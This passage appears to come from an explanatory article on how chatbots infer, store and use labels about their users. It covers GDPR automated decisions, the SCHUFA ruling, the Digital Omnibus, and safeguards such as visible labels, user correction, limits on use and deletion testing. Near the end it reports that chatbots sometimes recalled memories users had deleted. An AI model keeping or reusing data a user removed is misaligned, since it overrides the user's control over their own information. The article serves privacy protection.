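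Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. Simplifying an explanation of photosynthesis has no such effect. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The developer of a model that labels users may therefore be responsible for more than it expects if a bank or employer relies on the labels.

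In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act and the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would postpone the deadlines for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition where it is allowed, but leave the two bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged. It would also narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and make its wording on automated decisions more permissive. Developers should therefore check the consolidated text of both laws before relying on either.

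### Safeguards for stored labels

Users can challenge a label only if they can see it. A useful display would show the label, its date, the message that led to it and what it changes, for example "Novice in chemistry, from your question on 3 May; used to choose the length of explanations". A list of memories may not be enough. CITP notes that ChatGPT's memory now synthesizes earlier conversations, so the information that affects an answer may not match any single entry.

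Users should be able to correct a label without proving anything, at least when the label only affects how things are explained to them. The system should then keep the user's correction until they change it. Otherwise, the judge model may restore the old label after the next short question. Where a wrong label could be dangerous, as with ChatGPT's age prediction, a company may reasonably ask for evidence but should still offer a way to appeal.

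Limits on how labels are used matter most for preventing manipulation. A developer can pass the expertise label only to the component that words the explanation and withhold it from those that choose products, advertisements, prices or political content. It is also safer not to infer traits such as gullibility or loneliness without a specific protective purpose, because few legitimate uses need them and they would be the most useful to a manipulator. These limits don't stop a model from picking up the same cues by itself, so the developer still has to run counterfactual tests on the finished system.

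People can also reveal less to the chatbot. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. It might turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with 36 questions, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewritten versions as attributing less to the user. Human readers found the answers still useful in about nine cases out of ten. But the rewriting also removes context that might have improved the chatbot's advice, such as how long the person has been smoking.

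Labels should expire, since a novice may become competent within months, and users should be able to delete them sooner. But CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that chatbots could sometimes bring up memories that a user had deleted. Even if a company erases every copy of a label, a model can infer it again from the remaining conversations, so users also need the option of deleting those conversations or excluding them from future profiling. A developer can test deletion by sending the same questions several times from the account before and after deletion, and from a new account with no history. If the answers after deletion still resemble the earlier answers more than they resemble the new account's, some of the profile remains.
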